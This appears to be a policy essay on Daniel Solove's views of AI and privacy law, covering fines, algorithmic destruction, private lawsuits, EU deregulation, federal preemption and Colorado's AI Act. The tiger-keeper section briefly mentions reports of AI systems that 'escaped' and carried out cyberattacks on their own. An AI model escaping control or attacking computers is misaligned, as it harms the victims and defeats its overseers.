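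**Multi-stakeholder review.** In a 2025 article, Solove explains why he wants affected people to have a say, citing Ngozi Okidegbe's concern that poor people and racial minorities have little part in governing the algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial. He thinks the law could justifiably make developers consider the views of such groups, represented by associations. A parents' organization might have spotted the problem with employment gaps before the hiring program rejected anyone. But such review is itself a procedure, and a company could listen and change nothing, so the law would need to combine it with one of the other duties.

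### Fines, deletion and private lawsuits

These duties won't change companies' behavior much if breaking them is profitable. Solove suggests looking at enforcement as an amoral company would, by weighing the gain from a violation against the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a violation earns $100 million and the chance of punishment is one in ten, such a company will go ahead unless the fine exceeds $1 billion. Few fines come close to this, and Solove writes in his 2025 article that they rarely offset the money to be made from successful AI.

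The chance of getting caught is also low. In his testimony, Solove reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, brought only 101 internet privacy cases between 2009 and 2019. It enforces about eighty statutes, and in 2020 it had 61 staff working on privacy, compared with 745 at Germany's data protection agency in 2023. Cases can take from two to more than five years, and a company may replace the AI model in question several times before a case ends. He thinks that more money would help but that agencies will never have enough staff or political independence to enforce the law alone.

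Besides fining a company, regulators can order it to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data, a penalty known as algorithmic destruction. Deleting only the data leaves the model intact, an effect that the law professor Tiffany Li calls an "algorithmic shadow". In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete both the improperly collected data and the models the company had built with that data. Solove thinks algorithmic destruction could be appropriate if most of the data was improper or the algorithm does considerable harm. He considers it excessive if the developer wrongly included one person's data, and he can hardly imagine a regulator ordering OpenAI to delete a product worth billions. Li worries that it could ruin small startups. Regulators may therefore find the penalty hardest to use against the companies that would gain most from breaking the law.

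Solove's main answer is to let people sue. He told the Vermont legislators that the lack of this right in most state consumer privacy laws is a "fatal flaw". Lawsuits can compensate victims, whereas fines usually go to the state. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, and group lawsuits make it worthwhile to pursue violations that harm many people slightly. Private lawsuits continue when a new administration loses interest in enforcement. Solove says neither lawsuits nor regulators are usually enough alone.

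The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that private suits undermine agencies' work and clutter the courts, often over intangible or nonexistent harms. Citron and Solove respond in *Privacy Harms* that courts should recognize more kinds of privacy harm, and that in many cases plaintiffs shouldn't have to prove harm because harm is irrelevant to the suit's purpose. If the aim is to deter violations, for example, proof that the company broke the law may be enough. Dropping the requirement to prove harm would remove a large obstacle for people in the hiring applicant's position, but it would also make excessive damages more likely, since a company could owe money to millions of people who suffered very little.

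Solove replies that critics exaggerate the problem, that judges can reduce awards, and that high damages may improve compliance. Experience in Illinois gives some support to both sides. The state's biometric privacy law is Solove's leading example of a state law that lets people sue. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan of a worker's fingerprint could be a separate violation, and the legislature limited damages the following year. Lawmakers can apparently fix the worst excesses while keeping the right to sue, if they are willing.

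### AI companies and tiger keepers

In an October 2026 post, Solove compares AI companies with the owners of private tiger parks in the Netflix series *Tiger King*. News reports had described AI systems that "escaped" and committed cyberattacks on their own, and he thought reporters dwelt on the technology's power when they should have asked why the law let companies take such risks. If a tiger escapes and mauls somebody, nobody blames the tiger; its keeper is strictly liable, meaning he must pay even if he was careful.

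Solove compares AI companies with tiger keepers to show how much less the law demands of the companies, but his post doesn't say that they should be strictly liable. For solutions, he refers readers to articles by Farahany and Luiza Jarovsky. He wants more accountability, but the liability for design in his Wall Street Journal essay depends on negligence or recklessness, which is a lower standard than strict liability.

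Strict liability would suit some AI harms better than others. The usual argument for it is that certain activities remain dangerous however careful people are, so whoever profits from them should pay for the harm. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers fits this argument fairly well. A hiring program fits it badly, because it is hard to decide whether a rejection was a wrong at all. Even under strict liability, the woman in the example would have to prove that the program kept her from getting the job. An AI developer may also have less control over its model than a keeper has over a caged tiger, because it may have given the model to millions of users.

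The tiger comparison also bears on licensing, which made Solove uneasy in 2025. Strict liability doesn't require a license, so a company can release its product without waiting for permission. But tiger law goes beyond liability. Congress has banned private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos, and Solove's only regret is that it exempted existing owners. He also calls it bizarre that the law relies on AI companies to set their own guardrails. These remarks suggest more sympathy for control in advance than he showed in 2025. He may think that catastrophic risks justify delays that ordinary privacy risks don't, though he hasn't said so.

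In his post, Solove quotes a warning from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company can't pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount don't compensate victims or give the company more reason to be careful. For disasters of that size, the law would have to require precautions before release.

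## Whether Europe and the United States should loosen their rules

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for loosening Europe's rules in a September 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. He warned that EU privacy and AI rules "create the risk of European companies being excluded from early AI innovations" and recommended "light-handed rules". Solove quotes both phrases in *Privacy and AI Deregulation is the Wrong Answer*, a 2025 post. Early access matters because companies learn to use a new technology by working with its first versions. If a European firm waits for legal certainty, its American rivals may already have the customers and the experienced engineers by the time it starts. Europeans would then buy more of their AI from companies abroad.

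The American argument for looser rules is mainly about the number of legislatures whose laws a company has to follow. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. They describe two, in New York and Illinois, that would each have required its own reporting and regular outside audits. A large developer could probably comply with both, but the costs would add up for a small one. Frazier and Thierer therefore want Congress to preempt state AI laws, as it preempted state control of airline fares in 1978. They add that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI.

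### Solove's answer

Solove thinks regulation "steers" innovation without stifling it. In his posts and in *On Privacy and Technology*, he argues that good rules discourage harmful products and stop careless companies from gaining an unfair advantage over careful ones. He says many organizations spend a "pittance" of their profits on privacy compliance. He thinks innovation depends on publicly funded universities, freely shared research and talented people from around the world.

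Solove relies on Anu Bradford, a law professor, to explain why Europe has few large technology firms. She blames difficulty raising money and punitive bankruptcy laws, among other causes. In a November 2025 post, Solove called it "magical thinking" to expect that cutting the GDPR and the AI Act would produce a European AI industry. He wants the EU to strengthen its rules instead, and his book proposes ways to do so.

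Timing partly supports Bradford's comparison of Europe and America. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so that law can't have caused Europe's original lag. But Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, which weakens the argument from timing. The causes can also compound each other, since a legal bill hurts a startup more when it struggles to raise money. Her explanation is a good reason to doubt that deregulation alone would close the gap, but it doesn't show that lighter rules would have no effect.

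Solove's own example is weaker. He points out that Silicon Valley thrives despite California's strong privacy laws and high taxes, but the Valley had dominated computing for decades before the state passed its 2018 privacy law. The example suggests that an established industry can cope with strict rules. It doesn't show whether a new industry can grow under them, which is the issue for Europe.

He also concludes that AI chief executives never really wanted regulation, because they welcomed it in 2023 and turned against it when the political mood changed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, at least, did reverse his position. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models, and two years later he told another that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. But executives can change their minds, and a company can sincerely want one national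 law while opposing fifty state ones. Even an insincere company may be right about a rule's drawbacks.

Solove makes a more useful argument in his post "AI's Tax on Society". He writes that AI companies push costs onto everyone else, and that AI might not be viable in the market without this and constant cash from investors. Investors choose to risk their money, but people harmed by AI systems have made no such choice. If companies don't pay for that harm, their products look cheaper than they are and people overuse them. The catastrophic accidents that insurers may be unable to cover are an extreme case of this problem.

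This argument affects how to interpret evidence about innovation. If a company withdraws a product because it would have to pay for the damage the product causes, society may be better off without it. How often this is true depends on the size of the costs, and Solove acknowledges that AI has many beneficial uses.

### What companies report

The most detailed recent evidence on the AI Act comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and many companies liked its risk-based approach. They complained mainly about overlap, unclear definitions and missing guidance. N26, a German online bank, estimated that one of the Act's assessments overlapped by about 90% with what banking rules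 already required. Jungheinrich, a German manufacturer, worried about having to keep 20 to 50 documents up to date.

Some companies avoided high-risk AI altogether, and some had customers who were afraid to adopt it. Carsten Kraus, an interviewee, described small businesses that might want a camera to read a worker's face and stop a machine in an emergency, but didn't know whether this was legal. The Act bans emotion recognition at work with an exception for safety, so clear guidance might be enough to reassure them.

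Solove writes in his book that companies fail to innovate within the law because of "don't want to do", not "can't do". In an interview, BMW described a case that looks more like "can't". A company that adapts another firm's general-purpose model heavily enough can take on duties, such as having a copyright policy for the model, that only the original developer has the information to fulfil. The answer is a better division of duties, and Hacker and colleagues propose one.

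Solove's claim that regulation protects responsible companies also depends on someone punishing the careless ones, which fits his emphasis on enforcement. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment company, said that firms trying to comply with the AI Act were at a disadvantage because they spent heavily while others ignored it, and no authority was yet enforcing it. She also called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" for her own company.

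These interviews are good evidence of where the Act is confusing, but they can't show how much innovation Europe is losing. The researchers picked participants for variety, so the numbers don't generalize, and the companies had an interest in lighter rules. The German AI Association, a trade group, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The high-risk rules were almost a year from taking effect at the time of the interviews, so companies were largely describing what they expected. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the EU should clarify and disentangle its rules without weakening protections.

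Older evidence on the GDPR is harder for Solove to dismiss. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to be withdrawn, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This suggests that privacy law can reduce innovation as well as steer it. But the study doesn't show how many of the missing apps would have misused people's data, and findings from an app store in 2018 may not apply well to AI companies now.

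Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the European Commission presented its package of changes to EU digital law as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029. The EU economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so savings on this scale couldn't explain why Europe has so few technology giants. But the figure is a forecast of lower compliance costs and leaves out products that companies never launched, which are Draghi's main worry.

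### What the EU has changed so far

The Commission proposed the package, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The part that amends the AI Act, including the delay to its high-risk rules, is already law, but the GDPR part is not. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

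White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which determines what the law covers, but make it easier to train AI on such data. They would also change the rules on cookies. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who announced the agreement, said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl (2026), however, describes the position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training.

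The proposal may also weaken some of the individual rights that Solove thinks privacy law relies on too much. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* collection, reports that the Commission made its proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment, and that a European Trade Union Institute study found it would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. Organized workers can do more with such requests than a lone consumer, so Solove's doubts about individual control don't justify cutting this right.

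In his posts, Solove treats "simplifying" the GDPR as a euphemism for weakening it, but the word covers different kinds of change. Letting a bank file one risk assessment instead of two similar ones does the public little harm, while letting companies train AI on more personal data changes what they may do to people. Postponing the high-risk rules falls in between. Hacker and colleagues recommended adjusting deadlines because standards and guidance were late, but postponement also leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for longer. One of their interviewees, Jürgen Bering of the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, blamed much of the delay on companies and thought it hypocritical of them to use it as a reason to reopen the law.

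### Congress, the president and the states

Solove has said much less about preemption of AI laws. His criticism consists of a three-sentence cartoon caption on his blog. In it, he accuses the federal government of being "asleep at the wheel" while AI gets out of control, calls Congress's attempts to ban state AI laws "silly", and says President Trump is trying to threaten the states with an executive order. The caption makes his opinion clear but doesn't develop an argument for it.

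The first attempt was a broad ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Senators later shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband funding (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). On July 1, 2025, they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republicans tried again that November through a defense bill but failed again.

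Solove warns against AI exceptionalism, so he might have liked the moratorium's exemption for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Frazier and Thierer say most state privacy laws would have survived. But the moratorium covered any automated system whose score materially influences a human decision, even if the score comes from ordinary statistics. Courts might have had to decide whether a state could still require employers to test their hiring programs for unfair results. States could have lost the kind of rule Solove most wants, with no federal rule to replace it.

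Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Such an order can't repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order.

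Recent proposals in Congress offer more in return for overriding state laws. A June draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft applies to state laws on AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In his caption, Solove objects to banning state laws "instead of" making thoughtful federal ones, which leaves open whether he would accept such an exchange. Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026. Smith (2026),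 in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue after the November elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

Bullock sensibly suggests that these bills should displace state law only where Congress has made a federal policy of its own. A federal law on testing the most advanced models could replace state laws on the same subject but leave alone those on self-driving cars or hiring. He agrees that premature state rules can do lasting harm. But he wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden companies, and that most of the state bills people were counting would never pass.

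Solove finds that state consumer privacy laws are similar, even though Congress never made the states agree. This partly answers complaints about a patchwork, since state legislatures evidently can copy each other well enough to keep the differences manageable. But those laws all cover much the same ground, whereas state AI laws deal with subjects as different as chatbot safety and hiring. For instance, Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in certain mass layoffs. A company may have to follow many unrelated rules even if none of them conflict. Uniform laws are also not necessarily good ones, since the states mostly agreed on a notice-and-choice design for privacy that Solove considers a failure.

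### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating, one of the closest American equivalents to the substantive duties Solove favors. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2026), xAI argues that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' output to suit the state's preferred viewpoints, and it raises three other constitutional objections. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first attempt to overturn a state AI law under Trump's order. On April 27, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement after xAI and Colorado's attorney general agreed to it.

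The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis, who had supported a federal moratorium, signed the new version on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it requires companies to be more open about those tools and keep records. But it drops the duty of reasonable care and no longer requires impact assessments or risk-management programs, according to Davis Polk.

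According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general proposed detailed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Mills reported that month that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended, so enforcement may not begin when the law takes effect.

By Solove's standards, Colorado kept the less important half of its law. If a hiring program marks a woman down for time she spent raising a child, she might now learn more about the decision, but this law won't make the employer check whether the program is unfair to mothers. One new provision does fit his view that both the makers and the users of technology should be accountable. Holland & Knight (2026) report that it voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to another company,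 so neither an employer nor its software supplier can pass that cost on.

The original law never took effect, so neither its supporters nor its opponents can show whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away.
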